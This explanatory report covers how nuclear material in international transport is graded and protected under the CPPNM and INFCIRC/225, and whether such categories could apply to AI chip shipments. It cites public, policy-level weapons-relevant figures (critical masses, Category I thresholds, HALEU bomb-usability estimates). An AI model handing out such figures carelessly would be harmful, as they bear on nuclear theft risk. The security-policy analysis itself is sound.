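# Physical protection standards for nuclear material in international transport, and whether similar categories could protect AI chip shipments

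## How nuclear shipments between countries came to be protected by common standards

Physical protection means guarding nuclear material against theft and sabotage, with fences, locks, alarms, vetted staff and armed guards. Most nuclear material stays inside one country's plants and laboratories, but some fresh fuel is shipped to reactors abroad, and some used fuel from research reactors is returned to the country that supplied it. In transit, the material is outside the facilities that normally protect it, and it may pass through several countries, each with its own police. Two documents set the common standard for these journeys. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (the Convention) is a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. INFCIRC/225 is a set of recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes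 and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy. In recent years, some writers on AI policy have asked whether similar standards could protect shipments of AI chips.

### Theft, accidents and weapons programmes

A cask of nuclear fuel on its way across a border comes under three bodies of rules, each written for a different danger. Transport safety is about accidents: the cask has to survive a crash or a fire without leaking, and people near it must not receive too much radiation. Safeguards are about governments. IAEA inspectors check a state's accounts of its nuclear material to make sure that the state is not turning it into weapons. Physical protection is about thieves and saboteurs, who act against the wishes of the state that holds the material. (Some of them may work for the plant or the haulage firm.)

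The current treaty, the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005), gives each state four aims: to protect material against theft, to find and recover missing material, to protect material and facilities against sabotage, and to limit the radiological harm if sabotage succeeds. An act such as wrecking a lorry counts as sabotage only if it could endanger people or the environment through radiation.

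Safeguards and physical protection also differ in who does the checking. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 safeguards inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. Physical protection is entirely each state's responsibility. It has no comparable inspectorate, and the agency sends advisers only when a government asks. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records five such advisory missions in the year to June 2025.

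### What is worth stealing, and who guards it on the road

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (uranium in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235) matter most because they are the part of a nuclear weapon that a small group could hardly make itself. Enriching uranium to that level takes an industrial plant, typically with thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide, but someone who steals the finished material doesn't need them.

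The strictest protection category starts at only 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Five kilograms of uranium metal would fit in a coffee mug. Neither material gives off enough radiation to stop a thief from carrying it away unless it has been irradiated in a reactor. Used fuel is harder to steal because it is intensely radioactive and travels in casks that weigh many tonnes. The low-enriched uranium in ordinary power-reactor fuel would need further enrichment before anyone could build a bomb from it.

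A shipper, such as a fuel factory, hands the consignment to a carrier, such as a haulage firm or shipping line, which delivers it to a receiver. The Convention defines international transport as running from when the consignment leaves the shipper's facility until it arrives at the receiver's, so the rules also cover a night in a port warehouse. In each state a competent authority, usually the nuclear regulator, writes the protection rules, licenses the companies and enforces the licence conditions. Guards accompany or watch the consignment. Their job is to notice an attack, raise the alarm and delay the attackers until response forces, meaning police or soldiers, arrive, and they are rarely expected to defeat the attackers alone.

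The amended Convention gives the licence holder, which may be the shipper, prime responsibility for carrying out protection. The state is also responsible for the material, even beyond its own border, until another state has properly taken over that responsibility.

### From recommendations to a treaty, and back

The first common standards were IAEA recommendations. Lackner, in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, dates the earliest text to March 1972. The IAEA published an expanded version in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, named for its number in the agency's series of information circulars. The agency revised it in 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1999, and published the current Revision 5 in 2011.

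The Convention drew on the IAEA's recommendations and later influenced their revision. *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010) traces this history from the viewpoint of Australia's safeguards office, where all three worked. The Convention's drafters took over much of the 1977 revision of INFCIRC/225, including its table of material categories. States adopted the Convention in October 1979, it opened for signature on 3 March 1980, and it entered into force on 8 February 1987, after 21 ratifications. The IAEA then produced the 1993 revision of INFCIRC/225, partly to bring the recommendations into line with the Convention.

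The original Convention's protection levels, and the promises that states had to obtain before a shipment, applied only while material was in international transport. A few kilograms of plutonium therefore had a binding standard of protection on board a ship but none in storage at either end of the voyage. Parties did have to make the theft of nuclear material a crime wherever it happened, and to help one another recover stolen material. Otherwise, the article that set these limits, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), reserved each state's sovereign rights over domestic use, storage and transport. Governments probably regarded guarding their own plants as a domestic matter, close to policing and defence. They could not take that view of a consignment in transit, because each state along the route depends on how well the others guard it.

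Around 1999 Australia and several other parties began pressing for a revision of the treaty. In May 2001, four months before the attacks of 11 September, an expert group concluded that the international regime clearly needed strengthening. It also drew up twelve fundamental principles of physical protection from the advice in the 1999 revision of INFCIRC/225. The IAEA's Board of Governors adopted the principles in September 2001. Work on amending the treaty began that December and ended on 8 July 2005, when the parties adopted the Amendment with the twelve principles written into it.

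The Amendment extended the Convention to nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to nuclear facilities. Each party must now run a physical protection regime at home, with laws and a competent authority. The Amendment also added smuggling nuclear material across a border and attacking a nuclear plant to the list of crimes. Parties must also warn and help one another over sabotage.

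The specific protection levels in the Convention's annex still apply only to international transport. Domestically, a state must maintain an "appropriate" regime and follow the twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", which gives it a lot of discretion. Material in military use remains outside the treaty.

The Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it first. Only 36 of 143 had done so by May 2010, according to Everton and colleagues. *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists ratifications by the United States in July 2015 and by eleven states between 11 March and 8 April 2016, in the weeks around the last of four international summits on nuclear security. Nicaragua's ratification on 8 April was the 102nd and the last one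 needed, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016), and the Amendment took effect on 8 May.

The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025) counts 165 parties to the Convention, 138 of which have also joined the Amendment. Mongolia was the latest to do so, in April 2025. The other 27 are bound only by the original text. Comparing two OECD Nuclear Energy Agency membership lists, *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)* and its companion page on the Amendment, suggests that this gap matters less than its size implies, because none of the 27 has a nuclear power plant in operation. The more serious gap is that Iran, which runs a power reactor at Bushehr, and North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, have not joined even the original treaty.

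### What binds and what does not

The Convention is legally binding on its parties, but much of it is general. Everton and colleagues describe it as mainly setting out what to protect, while INFCIRC/225 gives the details of how. Even whether the twelve principles are binding can be disputed. When Belgium ratified the Amendment in 2013, it declared that it read the principles as guidelines that do not in themselves create legal obligations.

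INFCIRC/225 is legally binding only when two governments write it into an agreement, and many have. Australia, a large uranium exporter, requires buyers to accept the recommendations in all of its supply agreements. The United States and Canada have similar provisions. A few agreements also let officials observe the resulting security measures. Under a reprocessing arrangement between the United States and India, for example, officials may make consultation visits to the plants, where they can observe the perimeter and access points and visit the central alarm station.

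When agreements make INFCIRC/225 binding, a new edition does not apply to every country at once. Some agreements require the parties to follow all future revisions, while others name one particular revision. Lackner also reports that many regulators, particularly in countries with long nuclear experience, describe their states as following the spirit of the document rather than every word. Lackner therefore argues for modest changes in the next revision, which IAEA member states agreed to undertake in 2024.

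The treaty sets a few binding minimum requirements for a shipment between two parties. Any further protection depends on national law and any agreement between the two governments.

### Matching protection to the material and to the attacker

The Convention and INFCIRC/225 use a graded approach, in which the required protection rises with the consequences of theft or sabotage, because guarding all uranium as strictly as a bomb core would be extremely expensive and achieve little. Under the amended Convention, a state has to consider the nature of the material, how attractive it would be to a thief, the possible consequences of its loss, and the current threat. A state may reasonably decide that some of the lowest-risk material doesn't need to be in the formal regime, and "prudent management practice" is then enough. The table of three categories is the main tool for grading the rest.

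A category indicates how much protection a consignment needs, but not how good the guards have to be. To decide that, a state uses a design basis threat, which is a description of the adversary that a protection system must be able to defeat. The concept entered INFCIRC/225 with the 1999 revision. A hypothetical description might specify six attackers with automatic rifles and explosives, two vehicles, and an accomplice in the carrier's dispatch office. The competent authority sets the description, and the operator designs the system against it and tests whether it would hold. In this example, the operator can estimate how long the attackers would need to open the vehicle and remove the container, and whether response forces could get there sooner. Since the attackers have an accomplice, the operator can also examine who knows the route and the departure time.

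Such a description takes a lot of work to produce, which may not be justified for material of little use in making a bomb. Revision 5 lets a state use a threat assessment instead, which is a more general evaluation of the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible attackers.

States can agree on one table for grading nuclear material because a kilogram of plutonium could do much the same harm anywhere. Attackers differ between countries and change over time, so each state has to judge them for itself in its design basis threat. Everton and colleagues point out that the draft of Revision 5, the first revision after September 2001, did not contain the word "terrorism". The design basis threat was already flexible enough to include terrorists.

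A change in the threat sometimes affects how material is graded. INFCIRC/225 had long allowed states to place intensely radioactive material in a lower category, on the assumption that the radiation would disable a thief. Revision 5 advises them to think carefully before doing so if their design basis threat includes attackers who are willing to die.

### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a common yardstick for such chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip that does the same work twice as fast counts as two, and a mixed consignment can be expressed as a single figure. The conversion is rough, because a chip's speed relative to the H100 depends on the type of calculation and on the chip's memory. Shipments attract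 attention because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of accelerators, which are physical goods that have to be made and shipped. The United States restricts exports of the most capable ones, above all to China. A chip can leave the factory lawfully and still reach a forbidden buyer through a resale or a false customs declaration, after which it is hard to trace. Some people who want governments to control who can build advanced AI therefore argue for tracking and protecting these chips in transit, much as states do with nuclear material. They worry mostly about diversion, in which the buyer or a middleman is often complicit, and much less about armed robbery.

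## The table that sorts nuclear material into three categories

The Convention's second annex is a single table, and INFCIRC/225 contains the same table with slightly different footnotes. A consignment's category depends on which element the material is, which isotopes it contains, how much there is, and how radioactive it has become in a reactor. Category I material gets the strictest protection, including constant escort during the journey.

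| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g but less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g but less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
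| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | Never | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched above the natural level but to less than 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |
| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium, or fuel with less than 10% fissile content | | Any quantity | |

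The uranium-235 figures count only the weight of that isotope. Five kilograms of uranium-235 is the amount in about 5.4 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, a typical level for weapons, or in 25 kg enriched to 20%. Amounts below the Category III limits, along with fresh natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, need only prudent management practice.

### Element, isotope, quantity and irradiation

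Plutonium has a lower threshold than highly enriched uranium because a bomb needs less of it. The critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, is about 10 kg for a bare sphere of plutonium-239 metal and about 50 kg for one of nearly pure uranium-235. Bomb designers use much less than this by surrounding the metal with a material that reflects neutrons back into it and compressing it with explosives. Uranium-233, which forms when thorium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, has a critical mass much closer to plutonium's than to uranium-235's and has the same thresholds as plutonium.

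For uranium, the mix of isotopes matters as much as the amount. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Ordinary power-reactor fuel contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. One fresh fuel assembly for a large reactor holds roughly 20 kg of uranium-235, enough for Category III, and a whole shipload is still Category III. The uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

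The plutonium row has no such bands. Reactor-grade plutonium, which comes from power reactors, has the same thresholds as plutonium made for weapons, even though it contains more of the isotopes that emit stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. A 1997 US Department of Energy assessment, cited in *Science* by Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), supports this treatment. The department concluded that even a first-generation bomb design would reliably yield one or a few kilotons with reactor-grade plutonium. The table excludes only plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238. Engineers use the heat from this isotope to power spacecraft, but that heat makes it impractical for a bomb.

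The category changes at set quantities. A container with 1.99 kg of plutonium is Category II, and one with 2 kg is Category I, although the difference would hardly matter to a thief. Shippers can plan around the thresholds in any such table, for example by keeping each load slightly under the limit.

The fourth variable is irradiation. "Unirradiated" material includes material that has been in a reactor but gives off no more than 1 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation dose) per hour at one metre without shielding. Above that level, used fuel that started as natural or low-enriched uranium is Category II, even though it was Category III or lower when fresh. This is probably because the reactor has made plutonium inside it. Fuel that was Category I or II when fresh may drop one category while it stays above 1 gray per hour, so used research-reactor fuel that began as highly enriched uranium can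 travel as Category II.

Used fuel can move to a higher category during storage because its radioactivity decays. Old research-reactor fuel goes back to Category I if it still contains enough highly enriched uranium. The same could happen to ordinary power-reactor fuel after many decades. A used assembly contains several kilograms of plutonium, and on a strict reading the plutonium row applies once the assembly no longer counts as irradiated.

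The thresholds have hardly changed since 1989. That year's revision of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, has the same limits for Categories I and II. It has no 15-gram floor for Category III but exempts anything less than a "radiologically significant quantity". It also grades used fuel by the category of the fresh fuel, which puts used fuel from ordinary power reactors in Category III, one level lower than in the Convention. A footnote records that some member states wanted the table reviewed as soon as possible.

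### Why Category I starts well below a bomb's worth

IAEA safeguards inspectors use a different measure for the same materials, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Category I therefore starts at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium.

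Neither the Convention nor INFCIRC/225 explains how the drafters arrived at 2 kg and 5 kg, so the reasons these figures are lower than the significant quantities are partly guesswork. Part of the difference comes from their purposes. A significant quantity includes the material that a weapons programme would lose while converting and shaping the metal, so it is larger than the amount in a finished weapon, such as the roughly 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how large a loss they should be able to detect, and measurement error limits how low they can set it. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

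Guards don't have this problem, because they protect a sealed container and don't need to measure its contents to the nearest gram. A low threshold also helps against repeated theft. With the limit at 2 kg, a thief would have to steal more than four Category II loads of plutonium to collect 8 kg, and the authorities would presumably tighten security everywhere after the first one or two thefts. If Category I began at 8 kg, a single theft of a less protected load could supply almost a whole significant quantity.

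### Adding up everything on board

The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Material in Transport* (2015), a guide to applying INFCIRC/225, advises states to add together all the nuclear material on one conveyance when assigning a category, even if one container holds plutonium and another holds highly enriched uranium. A conveyance is a road or rail vehicle, an aircraft, or a ship or a section of one. Thieves who take a lorry get everything on it, and without such a rule a shipper could avoid the Category I requirements by dividing 10 kg of plutonium among six containers on the same vehicle.

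A kilogram of plutonium and a kilogram of highly enriched uranium aren't equally useful to a bomb maker, so adding their weights would give a misleading total. The usual method is to divide each amount by its own Category I threshold and add the results. With weights in kilograms, a load is Category I if:

(plutonium + uranium-233) ÷ 2 + (uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium) ÷ 5 ≥ 1

Suppose a lorry carries 1.2 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each is Category II by itself. But the plutonium is 60% of the 2 kg threshold for Category I, and the uranium-235 is 50% of its 5 kg threshold. These add up to 110%, so the load as a whole is Category I. With 0.5 kg of plutonium instead, the total would be 75%, and the load would be Category II.

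If a load is not Category I, the shipper repeats the calculation with the Category II thresholds and then, if necessary, the Category III thresholds. Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% enters the sum at Category II, where its uranium-235 counts against a threshold of 10 kg. Ordinary low-enriched uranium enters only at Category III. The formulas can give the wrong answer when a load falls exactly on a boundary. For example, 500 g of plutonium gives a sum of 1 for Category II, but the table puts it in Category III. The IAEA tells shippers to follow the table in such cases.

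The US rules give the same result for the example. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, calls a Category I amount a "formula quantity". Its *Appendix E to Part 73*, the regulation that applies the Convention's protection levels to American shipments, uses the two terms as synonyms. The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* (special nuclear material) defines a formula quantity as a total of 5,000 g or more, counting the grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium plus 2.5 times the grams of plutonium and uranium-233. The total for the lorry in the example is 2,500 + 2.5 × 1,200 = 5,500 g. Dividing this by 5,000 gives 1.1 again, because the factor of 2.5 is the ratio of the two thresholds, 5 kg and 2 kg.

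The two methods sometimes disagree about the lower categories. For example, a load might contain 0.9 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 5 kg in uranium enriched to 15%. By the IAEA's formula, the Category II sum is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the load is Category II. Under the American definitions, each type of uranium has its own Category II threshold and neither amount reaches it, so the load is Category III. The IAEA leaves the choice of method to each state, so a mixed load could in principle change category when it crosses a border.

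The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material in Transport* (2024) points out that material on separate lorries in one convoy may also need to be added together. The rule does not cover successive shipments. Ten lorries that each carry 1.9 kg of plutonium on a different day count as ten Category II shipments, although they carry 19 kg in total.

### Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%

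The formula for Category I has no term for uranium enriched to less than 20%. At 19.75% enrichment, 51 kg of uranium contains about 10 kg of uranium-235 and is Category II, as is 50 tonnes of the same uranium. The nuclear industry calls this material high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, and until recently it was rare outside research reactors. Many of the small reactors that companies now want to build would each need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of it.

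Kemp and colleagues trace the 20% line to a 1954 study by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded from the study that uranium enriched to less than 10% could not be used in weapons in any quantity, and that uranium between 10% and 20% could be used if someone had enough of it. The commission therefore allowed exports of uranium up to 20%, but only in quantities too small for a bomb. After another study in the mid-1960s, American security rules for domestic users exempted uranium enriched to less than 20% in any quantity. It is unclear why the quantity limit disappeared, because the details are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger in the small amounts at research reactors and expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, which would have made HALEU a minor worry.

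Kemp and colleagues estimated the explosive energy of a HALEU weapon using a formula from the wartime bomb project, which relates that energy to the size of the core and to how fast the chain reaction grows before the core flies apart. Using published data, they concluded that uranium above about 12% enrichment could make a practical weapon. At 19.75%, they estimate that between several hundred and about 1,000 kg would give an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. A 1,000 kg ball of the metal is 46 cm across. The complete bomb would be too heavy for most missiles, but a van or a boat could carry it.

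HALEU is mostly uranium-238, which spontaneously emits some neutrons that could set off the chain reaction too early. Kemp and colleagues reply that reactor-grade plutonium is about 300 times worse in this respect, after adjusting for critical mass, and that it has still worked in a test explosion. They also cite J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for more than two decades and told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10% enrichment. Mark had seen the classified evidence, so his testimony carries more weight than a calculation from open data.

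They propose two remedies. The first is to limit power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12% enrichment, so that no government could turn a stock of it into bombs within days. The second, if higher enrichments continue, is to protect large amounts of HALEU as Category I, which would help against thieves but not against a government that decided to make bombs from its own fuel.

Critics objected mainly to the limit on enrichment. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find the argument that this uranium could be used to make a weapon unconvincing in several respects. They also think any limit should be based on weighing the risk against the benefits of more enriched fuel, which they consider substantial. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, also raised concerns in an open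 letter to the editor of *Science*. Kemp and colleagues, by contrast, believe that a limit of 10 to 12% would have only modest economic consequences for many reactor designs.

The case for a higher category depends much less on how practical such a bomb would be. A higher category would leave reactor designs alone and only require better guards once the quantity was large enough. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) suggests a threshold of about 20 kg of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kg of uranium at 19.75% enrichment. Lyman, a co-author of the *Science* article, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. According to Lyman, published reports from US national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. To include the new threshold, the Category I formula would only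 need one more term, the uranium-235 in HALEU divided by 20.

A defender of the present table could reply that hundreds of kilograms of metal are hard to steal, and that Category II protection should detect the theft early enough for the police to recover the material. This argument is reasonable for a storage building, where thieves would have to load the uranium themselves, but weaker for a shipment already loaded on a lorry. It also doesn't explain why the table treats 50 tonnes the same as 51 kg.

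American regulators have started to move toward the critics' position. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons laboratories, replied to the *Science* article in January 2025. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from an arms-control research group that one of the article's co-authors helped to found, reports that NNSA was completing plans for a National Academies study of the risks. NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, listed the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel as important factors. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would require stronger protection against theft for HALEU. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) welcomes this provision but criticizes most of the rest of the rule, which would let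 reactor owners cut back their armed guards. Lyman speaks for the group there too, so its approval is not an independent opinion on HALEU.

None of this changes the Convention. The table is part of the treaty, so changing it would take another formal amendment, which could be as slow as the last. But the Convention's levels are minimums, so a government that accepts the critics' case can protect its own HALEU at the higher level straight away.

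### Radiation as protection against thieves

The one-level reduction for highly radioactive fuel relies on radiation to stop a thief. Revision 5 warns that radiation may not stop attackers who are willing to die. The IAEA guide accepts that even someone with only basic knowledge and resources could plausibly complete the theft before the radiation dose stopped them.

The threshold of 1 gray per hour is low for this purpose. A person who stood a metre from fuel at this level for an hour would absorb 1 gray, which can cause nausea but rarely kills. Without medical treatment, a dose of around 4 grays kills about half of the people who receive it, but usually only after several weeks. Fuel fresh from a reactor can deliver a fatal dose in minutes or less. Under the table, fuel that has cooled to just above the threshold gets the same reduction as fuel that almost nobody could approach.

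The assumption that radiation deters theft is particularly doubtful during transport. Used fuel travels in a heavily shielded cask, which would protect a thief driving it away as well as it protects the normal driver. The thief would face the full radiation only after opening the cask.

There are still good reasons to treat the fuel as less attractive. The cask's weight makes it hard to hide or to move to another vehicle. Extracting the uranium or plutonium would take a chemical plant with thick shielding and remote handling. Without that protection, the radiation would kill even people willing to die before they could finish. These obstacles justify the reduction better than the assumption that radiation would quickly kill thieves during the theft. The reduction is also optional, so a state that doubts the assumption can keep used research-reactor fuel in Category I.

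### Dilution and chemical form

The table has no column for chemical form or dilution, although both the 1989 revision of INFCIRC/225 and Revision 5 include them among the factors a material's category should depend on. Two kilograms of plutonium is therefore Category I whether it is a lump of metal smaller than a tennis ball, an oxide powder, or 5% of the heavy metal in fresh fuel that is mostly uranium. A thief who took the fuel would have to carry away more than 40 kg and chemically separate the plutonium before making anything from it.

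The US Department of Energy grades its own material more finely, by "attractiveness level" as well as by quantity. Level A is complete weapons, Level B is metal and other pure products that need little further work, Level C is high-grade material such as oxides and most fresh fuel, Level D is low-grade material such as weak solutions and process residues, and Level E is everything else. In the department's long-standing table, Category I starts at 2 kg of plutonium as metal but 6 kg as oxide. For highly enriched uranium, it starts at 5 kg of uranium-235 as metal and 20 kg as oxide. Low-grade material never reaches Category I by itself. As a result, 4 kg of plutonium as oxide is Category II for the department but Category I under the Convention.

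The IAEA guide gives states some room to do the same by adjusting or subdividing the categories, or by assigning particular materials to a category. For material in domestic storage, these changes can lower the required protection as well as raise it. But the Convention's table makes no allowance for dilution or chemical form, so a party that sends diluted plutonium across a border must still meet the protection level for the plutonium's full weight.

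That rigidity is probably right for international shipments. Chemically separating plutonium from uranium is difficult, but much easier than enriching uranium, and the method has been public for decades. How attractive a material is also depends on the thief's skill, which governments might judge differently. A shipping state could call a load low-grade while a transit state considered it a serious risk. With a table based on weights and isotopes, officials in both states can work out the same category from the shipper's documents.

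Finer grading isn't always stricter, either. The Department of Energy has traditionally put all uranium below 20% enrichment in Level E, which keeps it in the lowest security category whatever the quantity. Copying the scheme would give a state a more realistic view of oxides and solutions but make the problem with HALEU worse.

### The scale for radioactive sources

The IAEA grades radioactive sources, such as those in cancer-treatment machines and industrial gauges, on a different scale, because the worry is injury from radiation rather than a nuclear explosion. Each isotope has a D value, which is the activity (rate of atomic decay) at which an uncontrolled source could kill or permanently injure someone. Dividing a source's activity by its isotope's D value gives a ratio that puts all isotopes on one scale. Category 1 starts at a ratio of 1,000, Category 2 at 10, Category 3 at 1 and Category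 4 at 0.01, with weaker sources in Category 5. Cobalt-60 has a D value of 0.03 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second), so a hospital source of 150 terabecquerels has a ratio of 5,000 and is Category 1. Any source with a ratio above 1 is dangerous, but the IAEA considers it unrealistic to apply enhanced security to all of them, and for most common isotopes it sets the threshold for enhanced security in transport at 10.

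Small amounts of plutonium can be more dangerous as a contaminant than as bomb material. A 499 g load of plutonium is only Category III, but its radioactivity is about 15,000 times the limit that the transport safety rules set for plutonium in a package not built to survive a severe accident. Enhanced security starts at 3,000 times that limit. The IAEA therefore advises states to work out both the nuclear category and the radiological security level of such a load, and apply the stricter measures.

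## What states must promise each other before a shipment

A category sets how much protection a consignment needs, but on an international journey several governments must guard it in turn. None of them may post armed guards in another's port without permission. The Convention therefore requires one of them to obtain assurances, before the material leaves, that it will have the required protection all the way to the receiver. Each state then protects the consignment on its own territory.

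Articles 3 to 6 contain these duties, and the Convention's Annex I sets the levels of protection. Articles 3 and 4 are worded the same in the original *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) and the amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*. The 27 parties that have not joined the Amendment therefore have the same duties as the others to protect international shipments and obtain assurances.

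### Territory, ships and aircraft

Under Article 3, each party must take appropriate steps to ensure that nuclear material crossing its territory on an international journey receives the protection described in Annex I. It must do so "as far as practicable", within its own law and consistently with international law. The duty also covers material aboard ships and aircraft under the party's jurisdiction, but only when they are carrying it to or from that party.

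This last condition leaves a gap at sea. If a ship registered in Malta carries plutonium from France to Japan, Article 3 gives Malta no duty to protect it on the high seas, because the ship is not travelling to or from Malta. The ship is not normally under French or Japanese jurisdiction there either. The French government therefore has to obtain an assurance before departure that covers the voyage as well as the ports.

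### Which government needs an assurance

Under Article 4, this depends on whether the states at each end of the journey are parties.

| Sent from | Sent to | Who must have an assurance first |
|---|---|---|
| A party | A party | The shipping state, unless the receiving state agrees to obtain it |
| A party | A state outside the Convention | The shipping state |
| A state outside the Convention | A party | The receiving state |
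| A state outside the Convention | Another state outside it | Any party that the material crosses by land or internal waterway, or whose airports or seaports it passes through |

Paragraph 1 bars a party from exporting nuclear material, or authorising a company to export it, until it has received the assurance. Paragraph 2 sets the same condition for imports from a state outside the Convention. A party importing from another party doesn't need its own assurance, because the exporting state must already have one.

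Paragraph 3, on transit, applies only to shipments between two states that are not parties to the treaty. The transit state must refuse passage unless it has received assurances "as far as practicable". The paragraphs on exports and imports are stricter because they omit that qualification. The drafters may have thought that a transit state has little influence over two governments outside the treaty.

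Paragraph 4 requires each party to apply Annex I, under its own law, to journeys that begin and end in its territory but cross international waters or airspace, such as a flight from California to Hawaii.

Paragraph 5 requires the party responsible for the assurance to identify and inform in advance the states that the material will cross by land or internal waterway, or whose airports or seaports it will enter. The party doesn't have to inform a state that an aircraft flies over without landing, or one whose territorial sea a ship crosses without stopping at a port.

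Under paragraph 6, the shipping state can transfer responsibility for obtaining assurances to the importing state if that state is also a party and agrees. This could be convenient when the importer provides the ship and the escort. Paragraph 7 preserves each state's sovereignty over its territory, airspace and territorial sea.

### The levels in Annex I

Annex I has separate requirements for storage on the way and for movement.

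| Material | In storage on the way | On the move |
|---|---|---|
| Category III | An area with controlled access | Arrangements in advance among sender, receiver and carrier, and an agreement on when, where and how responsibility for the transport passes |
| Category II | An area under constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, inside a barrier with a limited number of controlled entrances, or an area with equivalent protection | The same as Category III |
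| Category I | The same as Category II, but open only to people whose trustworthiness the authorities have established, and watched by guards in close communication with response forces | The same as Category III, plus constant surveillance by escorts and close communication with response forces |
| Natural uranium, more than 500 kg | No specific level | Advance notification of the mode of transport and expected arrival, and confirmation of receipt |

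Annex I sets the same requirements for Categories II and III while the material is moving. If a lorry carrying 1.9 kg of plutonium stops overnight at a depot, the plutonium must be kept in an enclosure under constant surveillance, but Annex I does not require an escort on the road. It requires one only at 2 kg, when the load becomes Category I.

The handover agreement is between people or companies under the jurisdiction of the exporting and importing states. It might specify that the receiver's haulage firm takes over when a crane sets the container down on a particular quay, after both sides have checked the seals and signed for it. Without a fixed handover point, each company could believe the other was guarding the container.

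For Category I material, Annex I does not specify the number of escorts, whether they should be armed, or how quickly response forces should arrive. INFCIRC/225 has more on guards and communications, but two parties can meet the treaty's requirements with quite different arrangements.

Natural uranium falls below Category III, but Annex I still requires advance notice and confirmation of receipt for shipments above 500 kg, unless the uranium is in ore or ore residue. That much natural uranium contains about 3.5 kg of uranium-235. The threshold is low by commercial standards, since a single shipping container of uranium concentrate from a mine can hold many tonnes. With advance notice, the receiver knows when to expect a shipment and can raise the alarm if it doesn't arrive.

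### How a shipping state can rely on the others

Article 4 does not specify who has to give an assurance or what form it should take. Paragraphs 3.3 to 3.7 of INFCIRC/225 give more guidance. They recommend that a state protect material within its borders, and on ships and aircraft registered to it when they carry the material to or from that state, until another state takes over. The IAEA's 2015 transport guide explains how to apply these paragraphs.

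Before authorising a shipment, the shipping state should make sure that every other state involved, including transit states, is ready to accept its share of the responsibility. It has four ways to do this:

- verify that they are all parties to the Convention
- conclude formal agreements with them on physical protection
- obtain formal declarations that they will follow internationally accepted guidelines
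- check that the necessary licences or authorisations exist and contain suitable protection arrangements

Membership of the Convention is the easiest of these to verify. It shows that a government has accepted a legal duty, but not that a particular port has a sound fence or that the local police have a plan. A licence for the specific shipment is better evidence, because an official has at least had to consider that consignment. A formal agreement gives the shipping state a specific promise to invoke if something goes wrong.

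For Category I, the guide recommends a written agreement between the states concerned, whichever option they choose. States may also make one for Categories II and III, but Category III material normally travels with ordinary commercial carriers. Armed guards are a particular reason to put the agreement in writing, and governments may have to negotiate it themselves because a shipping company probably can't. For Categories I and II, the shipping and receiving states should also agree on how they will stay in contact about the shipment and who will plan the response to an attack.

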